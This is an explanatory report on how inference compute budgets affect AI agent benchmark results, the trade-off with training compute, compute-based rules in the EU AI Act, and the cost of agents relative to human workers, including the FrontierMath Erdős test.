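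An evaluator can use the time tasks take humans to help choose a token budget for a whole benchmark, but it is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on a particular task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with token use on 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The rank correlation was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. These tasks cover a narrower range of lengths than AISI's, and the token counts include waste, such as repeatedly opening and editing the same files.

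### Runs of a billion tokens

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, allows far larger budgets. An agent receives a program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation and some example tests. It must write a new program that produces exactly the same output. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests, so an agent can't succeed by storing the expected outputs in a table.

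The original paper capped most attempts at 1 billion tokens. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. One run without a time limit, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to recreate gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command.

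These results show that an agent can make use of a very long run when it has an exact target and can test its work at any point. They are weaker evidence about ordinary software projects, where developers also have to decide what the program should do. The original programs are open source, so the models had probably seen some of the code in training. Epoch AI found that models recreated several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they apparently had. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the successes, but it could have contributed to them.

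According to the technology news site The Decoder, every model failed on the most complex programs, even with large budgets. The site reported that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch with 56%.

### When a flat curve is a real limit

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if the last doubling of the budget raises success by less than about 0.3 points, which is equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short cyber exercises at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six models' curves were flat by 16,000 tokens.

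The rule is very sensitive to chance on a small benchmark. With 12 FrontierMath problems and five attempts at each, a curve is based on only 60 attempts. A single success after the halfway point counts as growth of 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget, so one lucky run can make a flat curve count as rising.

A curve can also flatten because agents stop before using up their budget. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of unsuccessful attempts ended when the model began repeating itself, so raising the cap could not have helped them. On TerminalBench, where the curves were still rising, more than a third of unsuccessful attempts ran out of tokens.

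On HealthBench, one attempt with the full 10 million tokens reached the researchers' pass mark 50% of the time, while at least one of ten attempts with 1 million tokens each did so 78% of the time. This suggests the flat curve came partly from relying on a single attempt. However, single attempts usually stopped early, so the ten attempts together also used more tokens.

The language model that graded the HealthBench answers was also inconsistent. The researchers argue that its errors cancel out because they go in both directions. But counting a success whenever any of ten attempts passes favours attempts the grader overrated, so these errors could account for some of the increase.

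Better feedback can let a model keep improving past the point where its score had levelled off. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, the scores of five of the six models, including Opus 4, levelled off before the budget cap. With feedback, Opus 4 was one of two models still improving at the cap, so its earlier plateau was not the limit of its capability.

The clearest case of a limit in the model itself is Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Its progress leveled off as the budget rose, after it had completed few of the steps, while newer models kept advancing under similar conditions. Mythos Preview also leveled off, but it had few steps left to complete.

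These studies count an attempt as successful if the agent finds a right answer at any point, which is more generous than judging its final answer. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, judged the final answer on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. They made agents continue until the text reached a set length, without summarising it. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and agents failed some tasks with a large budget that they had solved with a small one. Running several attempts in parallel produced more right answers, but the agents often failed to pick them out.

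The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. AISI's curves show how often a correct answer appears anywhere in a long attempt, while Li, Ming and colleagues show how often a user would receive it. Li, Ming and colleagues also made their agents continue past the point where the agents would have stopped, with a growing record of past work in context. The models they tested included GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, but none of the 2026 models that AISI tested.

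An agent can also get stuck on its first plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents assigned to improve other language models through further training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. A larger budget for the same attempt does little to fix this, but a new attempt might start with a better plan.

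Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, worked out when starting again is the better choice. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 tasks that have a numerical score and no known best answer, such as packing shapes tightly or making code run faster. As a baseline they used independent attempts, keeping the best result. If n attempts compete with m others, each is equally likely to produce the best result of all, so the group of n wins with probability

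n ÷ (n + m)

In Elo, the rating system used in chess, the best of n independent attempts leads the best of m by 400 × log10(n/m) points. Making ten times as many attempts therefore gains 400 points on any task. An agent that gains less than this from a tenfold increase in budget would do better to make new attempts than to continue the same one.

Some agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in token budget early on, which means they were making good use of their previous work. By 100 million tokens, all four agents were still improving in the combined results, but they were gaining less. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points.

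McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern at smaller budgets. On TerminalBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did better than a single attempt only when the total budget was close to the cap. With a smaller total, each attempt was too short to make much progress. The newest models gained the least from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one.

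*EdgeBench* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to agents' performance as they spend more time on a task. Such curves always level off, so a good fit doesn't prove that the agents have reached a real limit.

When agents stop improving, a comparison with people can show that better solutions are still possible. On a programming contest problem, Liu and colleagues found that agents stopped making much progress within a day, while the strongest human contestants improved for days and eventually overtook them. The limit therefore came from the agents and the way they worked, not the problem.

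## Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer can often reach the same score either by training a stronger model that answers briefly or by training a weaker model and letting it reason for longer or try more often. An equal-capability curve plots the combinations of training compute and inference compute per task that reach a given score. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) draws such curves for several techniques. With training on the horizontal axis, inference on the vertical axis and both marked in factors of ten, each curve looks roughly like an L. The vertical part marks the minimum training compute that can reach the score, and the horizontal part marks the minimum inference compute, however much of the other is used. A developer can exchange one for the other at a reasonable rate only near the bend.

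### Why the exchange fails at both ends

The foot comes from the way models learn. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, relates a model's loss (its error in predicting text) to its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to training runs. A smaller model uses less compute per token, but it also makes A/N^a larger. To keep the loss the same, the developer must add training data until B/D^b has fallen by as much as A/N^a rose. Since B/D^b can't fall below zero, a model below a certain size can't reach the target loss, however much data it is trained on.

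The table shows this with round, hypothetical numbers. Both exponents are 1/3, and the first row is the model that reaches the loss with the least training compute. In that model, A/N^a and B/D^b are equal, so for the same loss A/N^a can at most double, which would take a model an eighth the size of the first row's model.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
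| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 50 billion | 4.9 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 25 billion | 28 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 17 billion | 330 trillion | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 14 billion | 3,000 trillion | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 12.5 billion | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

Halving the model's size once takes only 23% more training compute, but going from 17 billion parameters to 14 billion takes eight times as much. Using DeepMind's fitted constants, Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that a developer could cut inference compute about 5-fold by using about 16 times the training compute, after which further cuts would require far more training compute for little savings.

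Changing the model's size can't save training compute here, because the first row already uses the least. A developer who wants to train less has to use more compute on each answer, through longer reasoning or more samples. That fails when the weaker model has almost no chance of solving the problem, or when the system can't recognise a right answer among many wrong ones. AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, could submit only ten programs per problem. In its results, extra samples could reduce training compute by a factor of about 10 while increasing inference compute by a factor of 28. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that if every program were checked automatically, a million times the inference compute could replace a thousand times the training compute. They had little confidence in that figure, since it extends the fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and similar results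 in mathematics levelled off.

Reasoning models are still limited in how much accuracy they can gain from more inference compute. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models and found that accuracy rose quickly with inference compute up to a point that depended on the task, then flattened.

### What a tenfold saving in training costs

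*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimated how much inference compute can substitute for training compute in newer models. It grouped public benchmark runs by training compute and tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70% using 111,300 tokens for the whole benchmark, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

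1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14.4, and log10(14.4) ≈ 1.2

Cutting training compute tenfold therefore took about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Ruiloba Portilla gives 1.4 orders, which would be 25 times as many. The corrected figure still falls within Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate of one to two orders for most language tasks.

Inference compute depends on model size as well as the number of tokens. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the optimal number of parameters grows roughly as the square root of training compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would then have 3.2 times fewer parameters, so generating 14.4 times the tokens would take only 4.6 times the inference compute. Real models can differ in size by much less. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with nine times the compute of gpt-oss-20b, but it has only 1.4 times as many active parameters.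 The groups also mix models from different companies and dates, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate, so the exchange rate could be much too high or too low.

The rate also depends on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more. Each estimate comes from just two settings, but the larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks. This suggests that inference replaces training least well on hard tasks, because a small model that gains little from each extra token is a poor substitute for a large one. Ruiloba Portilla, however, concludes that inference replaces training best on hard tasks.

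Two simplified models support this second reading. In the one analysed in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra samples beat extra training if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) models failures as falling with repeated tries according to a power law. In this model, more training makes failures fall faster by raising the exponent, up to a limit, so a developer should put more compute into training until the exponent stops rising.

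### How expected use changes the split

A developer pays for training once and for inference on every run. If a model handles T tokens over its lifetime, its total compute is

6ND + 2NT

The models in the table all have the same loss, so the best choice depends on T. The 50-billion-parameter model uses less total compute than the 100-billion one after 2.8 trillion tokens. The example site from the first section produces 1.5 billion tokens a second, so it reaches that number in about half an hour. At that rate, the 25-billion model uses the least total compute after ten hours, the 17-billion model after 13 days and the 14-billion model after a year. These figures assume that every model needs the same number of tokens per task.

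Companies train small models for much longer than the Chinchilla law recommends, a practice called overtraining. The law's usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, but Google trained its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, or about 890 per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the size of new models relative to the Chinchilla recommendation falls by about 42% a year.

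When a model will work on only a few hard problems, it makes sense to use less compute for training and more for inference on each problem. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected companies to offer cheap-to-run versions to the public, and to use more inference to get better results internally or for a small number of customers.

### Training a model for repeated sampling

Until recently, researchers mostly studied how best to train a model separately from how best to sample from it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) combined the two questions in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They set one budget for training and another for inference, counting inference as 2N FLOP for each of k samples from a model with N parameters. At a fixed inference budget, a model a tenth the size gets ten times as many samples. They searched for the model size, amount of data and number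 of samples that gave the best results, counting a question as solved if any sample was right.

The researchers used 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They tested them on eight simple tasks, four from public benchmarks and four with questions that other AI models had written. One of their two methods added a term for the number of samples to the Chinchilla law:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^c

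The other predicted the share of questions solved directly. Both recommended much smaller models, trained for much longer, than the Chinchilla law does.

The researchers checked this with models they had trained themselves. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and solved 49.9% of questions. The best model from the standard range had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3%. Both had the same training and inference budgets. The small model used about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and 27 samples, while the large one used 21 tokens per parameter and two samples.

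Overtrained models did better on all eight tasks, though some scores were very low, such as 0.14% versus 0.07% on a set of easy science questions. The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks, but the recommended amount of overtraining was smaller. That fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

The study shows that plans for sampling should affect training, but it doesn't establish how small a leading model should be. Its forecasts extend to 10^25 FLOP of training, about 400,000 times the largest run it used. It also counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, which assumes a perfect verifier. Without one, the small model would lose some or all of its advantage.

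### Ord's case against scaling reinforcement learning

Developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and the training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that scaling up this form of training gives poor returns compared with scaling up inference.

In the case he examined, reinforcement learning improved answers somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning, but it helped much more by enabling the model to make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. The training took little compute, but users have to pay for the longer chains every time they use the model.

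The next premise comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In one, using about 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on the AIME maths contest from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, using about 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it from 33% to 66%. Ord took the second slope to be half the first, so raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would require twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 showed a rise from 26% to 88% when reinforcement learning compute increased by about that factor.

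He then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last, and earlier research suggested that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same improvement, it would have to grow a million-fold to match one step.

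Ord's last premise is that scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute only because it started so small. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute adds about 9% to the total. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought other companies were close. He concluded that most further gains from this approach would have to come from more inference.

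Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference is often the better use of compute when a model can already solve a task given enough inference. But it disputes the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord read the slopes from a few points, and small differences in those readings change the result a lot. Taken at face value, a rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a 60-point climb needs about 4,300 times the compute. The readings from the o3 chart give about 7,400 times.

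Better algorithms could make a larger difference. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3. If a leading developer doubled the slope on Ord's chart, the same gain would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000 times. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost of training. Epoch AI also doubts that the cost of inference will remain a burden, because the price of a given capability falls quickly.

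Ord also compared later models and noted that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. His rule predicts this if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but that tenfold increase is an assumption. The charts therefore support his view that inference gave the better return in OpenAI's early reasoning models, but they can't show how much worse the return on reinforcement learning is today.

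The two forms of compute are also not always interchangeable. Reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve tasks that it previously couldn't solve with any amount of inference, which moves the vertical part of the L. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve tasks that older ones can't, but their data combine every kind of training improvement, so the data don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

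### Can a larger inference budget let a weaker model keep up?

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines a related but simpler case, in which two developers have equally well-trained models but one developer's inference budget grows exponentially faster than the other's. The paper calls a performance measure "meek" if the gap between the two models on that measure eventually closes, and "mighty" if it does not.

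Any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions solved, is provably meek. A measure without a limit, if it grows smoothly enough, is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Even a score that gains the same number of points from every tenfold increase in compute grows too fast, so the gap remains.

Whether the gap between the two developers grows or shrinks can depend on how it is measured. On the earlier hypothetical benchmark, the average failure rate after k tries is 1/(k + 1). Both developers start with 10 tries per task, and each year one doubles its tries while the other multiplies them by ten. The gap in their success rates shrinks from 3.8 percentage points after one year to 1.2 after three. Over the same period, the slower developer goes from failing about 5 times as often as the other to about 120 times as often.

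Time horizons have no upper limit, but Fogelson and colleagues treat them as meek so far, citing sharply diminishing returns from extra inference. AISI's cyber results fit this view less well. If the horizon follows the power law estimated from AISI's two budgets, the gap in hours will keep widening.

Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when the models also differ in training, because researchers have yet to establish a law that covers both kinds of compute. The formula fitted by Roberts and colleagues is a first step toward such a law for repeated sampling. With unlimited samples, the term G/k^c falls to zero, but the terms for parameters and data remain. Under this formula, if those remaining terms exceed the stronger model's total, the weaker model can never catch up. Roberts and colleagues chose the formula's form and fitted it to very small models, so it is weak evidence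 about where the limit lies for large ones.

### Laws that count only training compute

Several AI laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold attaches any obligation to inference.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of such models must assess their risks, test them for dangerous capabilities, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German magazine article. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can restrict access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

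Equally capable models can fall on different sides of such a threshold. In the earlier table, the 25-billion-parameter model falls below 10^25 FLOP and the 17-billion-parameter model above it, although both have the same loss. The developer of the smaller model used more compute in training so that the model would need less to run. In the GPQA Diamond example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with ten times as much by using 14 times as many tokens at inference, and it remains far below the threshold.

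*Beyond Training* suggests that repeated sampling and longer reasoning can give a model trained with 10^24 FLOP a capability that would otherwise take 10^26. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute could allow this hundredfold reduction in training compute for tasks that involve sequential reasoning or divide into easier parts. The GPQA Diamond comparison covers only a tenfold reduction, so it doesn't show that a hundredfold reduction is generally possible.

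The extra inference would be expensive for a company with millions of users, but not for a group that needs only a few answers, which may be enough for some misuse. A threshold on training compute is therefore more likely to miss rare uses with a high cost per answer than mass-market ones.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that regulators should include inference in any compute-based measure of performance. Such a measure is harder to apply than a training threshold, because the training total is known when training ends, while the inference per task depends on each user. Ruiloba Portilla would keep training thresholds but account for the possible gains from inference when setting them. Those possible gains matter for MIRI's proposed international agreement, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

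Developers can also use inference compute to generate training data. They let a model use a large amount of compute to answer questions, keep its best answers, and train a new model to produce similar ones directly. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for regulation depend heavily on whether companies use the extra inference to serve customers or to train models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that cheaper inference makes it more affordable to repeat this process, but public data do not show whether companies are doing so. A threshold covers all the compute used to develop such a model only if it includes the compute that generated the training data.

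Article 51 of the AI Act, which Prighter reproduces, allows the Commission to classify a model that falls below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and to change the threshold itself. So far, the pressure to change it comes from the number of models above it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Raising the threshold would exempt some of those models, but it would also make it easier for developers to stay below it by making up for less training with more inference.

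## The difference between what is possible and what is affordable

A bigger inference budget can let an agent complete a harder task, but a company will only pay for it if the result is worth the money. METR's time horizons don't account for this, because they measure the best a model can do at any cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated that in the seven years since GPT-2, models' parameter counts had grown about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Together, these increases mean about 400 million times as much arithmetic per task. Better chips and algorithms have offset much of it, but Ord thought it plausible that the cost of top performance had still grown exponentially.

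### What an agent costs per hour

Ord's measure is

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon ÷ length of that horizon in human hours

An agent with a 2-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 2 hours. If it spends $30 on each attempt, its hourly cost is $15, however long the agent itself takes. Because half the attempts fail, an hour of finished work costs about $30 on average.

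Ord took his figures from a METR chart that plots time horizon against cost, both on logarithmic scales. Points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line. The curve for people is close to such a line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten.

The sweet spot is the point on a model's curve where its average cost per hour is lowest. There, 10% more spending makes the horizon 10% longer. Ord says diminishing returns set in at this point, but on an S-shaped curve they set in earlier. The average cost per hour keeps falling after that, as long as the next hour costs less than the average.

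The saturation point is where 10% more spending adds only 1% to the horizon. Ord admits that the choice of 1% is somewhat arbitrary. At that point, each extra hour of horizon costs ten times the average, or $130 for an agent that averages $13 an hour.

| Worker | Hourly cost | Where on the curve | Share of human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $120 | any length | 100% |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | sweet spot | 0.3% |
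| Grok 4 | $13 | start of its plateau | 11% |
| GPT-5 | $13 | 45-minute tasks | 11% |
| GPT-5 | $120 | 2-hour tasks | 100% |
| o3 | $40 | sweet spot | 33% |
| o3 | $350 | full horizon, 1.5 hours | 290% |

For GPT-5, going from 45-minute to 2-hour tasks raised the cost per task from about $10 to $240, or roughly ten times the spending for each doubling of task length. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and current models may have quite different costs. AISI's later cyber tests gave a better return, with 20 times the budget for tasks 7 times as long, but the budget per hour of human work still nearly tripled.

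Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending, and that practical use will fall further behind the trend.

The chart has serious weaknesses for this purpose. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, an older model. Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower, so he warned against relying on the finding that these models cost as much as people. A second METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars, includes more models. It shows the same correlation but a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate the strength of the correlation.

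Ord's method can also overstate the cost of a typical task. The cost on METR's chart is a spending limit that applies to every task, and the horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths. Suppose a $40 limit lets an agent complete some four-hour tasks, which raises its fitted horizon to two hours. The method divides $40 by two hours and gets $20 an hour, even if the agent usually completes two-hour tasks for $10, or $5 an hour.

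### Cost as a share of human cost

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that an agent's bill can rise for two reasons. The agent may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them, or its compute may cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Only the second reason brings AI closer to being too expensive to use.

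Suppose an agent does one-hour tasks for $6 each, which is 5% of the cost of a person at $120 an hour. If its successor does four-hour tasks for $24 each, it still costs 5% as much as a person, and developers could repeat that improvement many times. If the successor costs $240 per task instead, it costs 50% as much as a person, and one more step like that would make the agent five times as expensive as a person.

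Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was affordable, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In his charts, a model's cost rises in line with the human cost up to some task length, after which the returns get much worse. For better models, that point comes at a longer task length. He drew these curves from what he calls "fake data", so they illustrate his claim but are not evidence for it.

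Greenblatt's distinction matters for anyone who looks only at the total bill, but Ord's measure already accounts for task length. Dividing Ord's hourly cost by the human wage gives Greenblatt's share, shown in the last column of the table. Ord and Greenblatt disagree about whether that share rises from one generation of models to the next. The answer may depend on where along the curve people use the models. Grok 4 cost 0.3% of the human rate at its sweet spot and 11% at the start of its plateau, and METR's headline horizons are closer to the plateau.

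### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

All of Ord's models were among the best available when they came out, so his data can't show how much cheaper the same performance becomes later. Epoch AI made this objection in February 2026 and estimated, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million to reach the same accuracy. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about 3 over those eight months, equivalent to a factor of about 5 per year.

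Costs are falling partly because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, newer models reason more concisely, and both chips and the software that runs the models are improving. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that costs were falling by a factor of 13 a year. It notes that models may have a minimum useful size, and that imitation works especially well on benchmarks, so the cost of real work may fall more slowly.

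At the same time, the cost of the best available score has been rising. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the model with the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen at once. If computation gets 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

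The estimates are uncertain, particularly for software. On SWE-bench Verified, the central estimate is that prices fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but the 90% interval runs from a 1.5-fold rise to a 32-fold fall. Each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models. The rate also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest.

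Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much progress depended on higher spending. At a constant cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast, but the slowdown was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified and a set of competition maths problems. Greenblatt's explanation doesn't account for the rising cost of record scores here. A benchmark's questions stay the same and people would charge no more to answer them, so the best model's cost did rise relative to theirs. But the study compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show how close that cost is to a human wage.

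Ord's concern and Epoch AI's reply are compatible, because a result can be too expensive at first and cheap later. If it initially costs R times what a buyer will pay, and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, then

years until affordable = log R ÷ log f

On Ord's figures, o3 at its full horizon cost 2.9 times as much as a person. If its price fell at Epoch AI's rates, it would cost the same as a person after six to eight months, and a tenth as much after about one and a half to two years.

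The wait will keep growing, as Ord expects, only if R rises with each generation of models. If R rose as fast as the cost of record scores did in Gundlach and colleagues' data, each year of progress would add between half a year and 1.8 years to the wait. At the low end, what is affordable would still advance at about two thirds of the speed of what is possible. If R is below 1, the result is affordable from the start. Greenblatt thinks R is usually below 1, so his disagreement with Ord is about the size and trend of R.

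### Price per token and price per task

A task can become more expensive even when the price per token falls. If the price falls by 40% and an agent uses twice as many tokens, the task costs 20% more.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated that list prices per token for models of equal ability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly over that period, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more ability for similar money. The decline came in steps, and there was none from January to July 2026.

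A 40% fall makes tokens about 1.7 times cheaper each year, far less than the 5 to 10 times that Epoch AI estimates for a given capability. One reason is that Zhu's index covers models at all levels of ability, while Epoch AI's figure tracks the cheapest way to reach one level. A buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model would see prices fall at closer to Epoch AI's rate.

The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* went further and claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens. Zhu withdrew that result in November. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that had been the cheapest for some level of performance. The revised estimates range from a sizable fall to a steep rise. None is statistically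 distinguishable from no change, so they don't support Ord or contradict Epoch AI.

List prices also differ from what customers pay. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September. Frontier models' share of usage dropped from 53% to 45% between early August and September, so some of the fall in the average price was probably due to businesses switching to cheaper models rather than to price cuts.

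The choice of model can affect the cost of a task more than a year of falling prices. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents on data analysis and found that a task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with GLM, an open model. GPT-6 Astra cost over 150 times as much, though the two models didn't necessarily do the work equally well. Costs are also hard to predict for any one model. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that token use varies widely even between runs of the same agent on the same problem.

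### Unsolved mathematics at $300 a problem

The cost of failed attempts matters most on problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 open problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that allows software to check every step. It got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours.

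GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the expected cost per solution is about $10,000, since 68 attempts at $300 each come to $20,400 for two solutions.

That figure is what the test would have cost under its own rules. Epoch AI had metered Astra at another model's prices, so the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also solved a third problem in that run, but the solution didn't count because its $405 cost was over the limit. The run's actual cost was about $37,000, or about $12,000 for each of the three solutions.

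Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Altogether it spent more than $220,000, and Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $330 each on average and about $4,600 in total, roughly 2% of the spending. Including failures, the average cost per solved problem was about $44,000. Astra failed all 172 completed attempts on the 56 unsolved problems that Epoch AI tried more than once. Nobody knew in advance which five problems Astra could solve, so a buyer would have had to pay for the failures too.

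Whether this is expensive depends on the alternative. At Ord's $120 an hour, $10,000 pays for about two weeks of human work, and problem 1 had been open since 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom say the price may be considered modest for an important open problem. The Lean requirement may also raise the cost, since the budget can run out while a model is formalising a correct argument. OpenAI's model resolved another Erdős problem in 18 pages, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

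By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. AI could therefore solve more of the problems than Astra's results suggested, but estimating the cost of those solutions would require knowing how much OpenAI spent, including on failed attempts.

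### When people become the better buy

In July, METR (2026) proposed a more direct comparison, the expenditure horizon. METR gives agents and people the same kind of optimisation problem and plots improvement against total spending. Agents tend to do better with small budgets and people with large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the curves cross.

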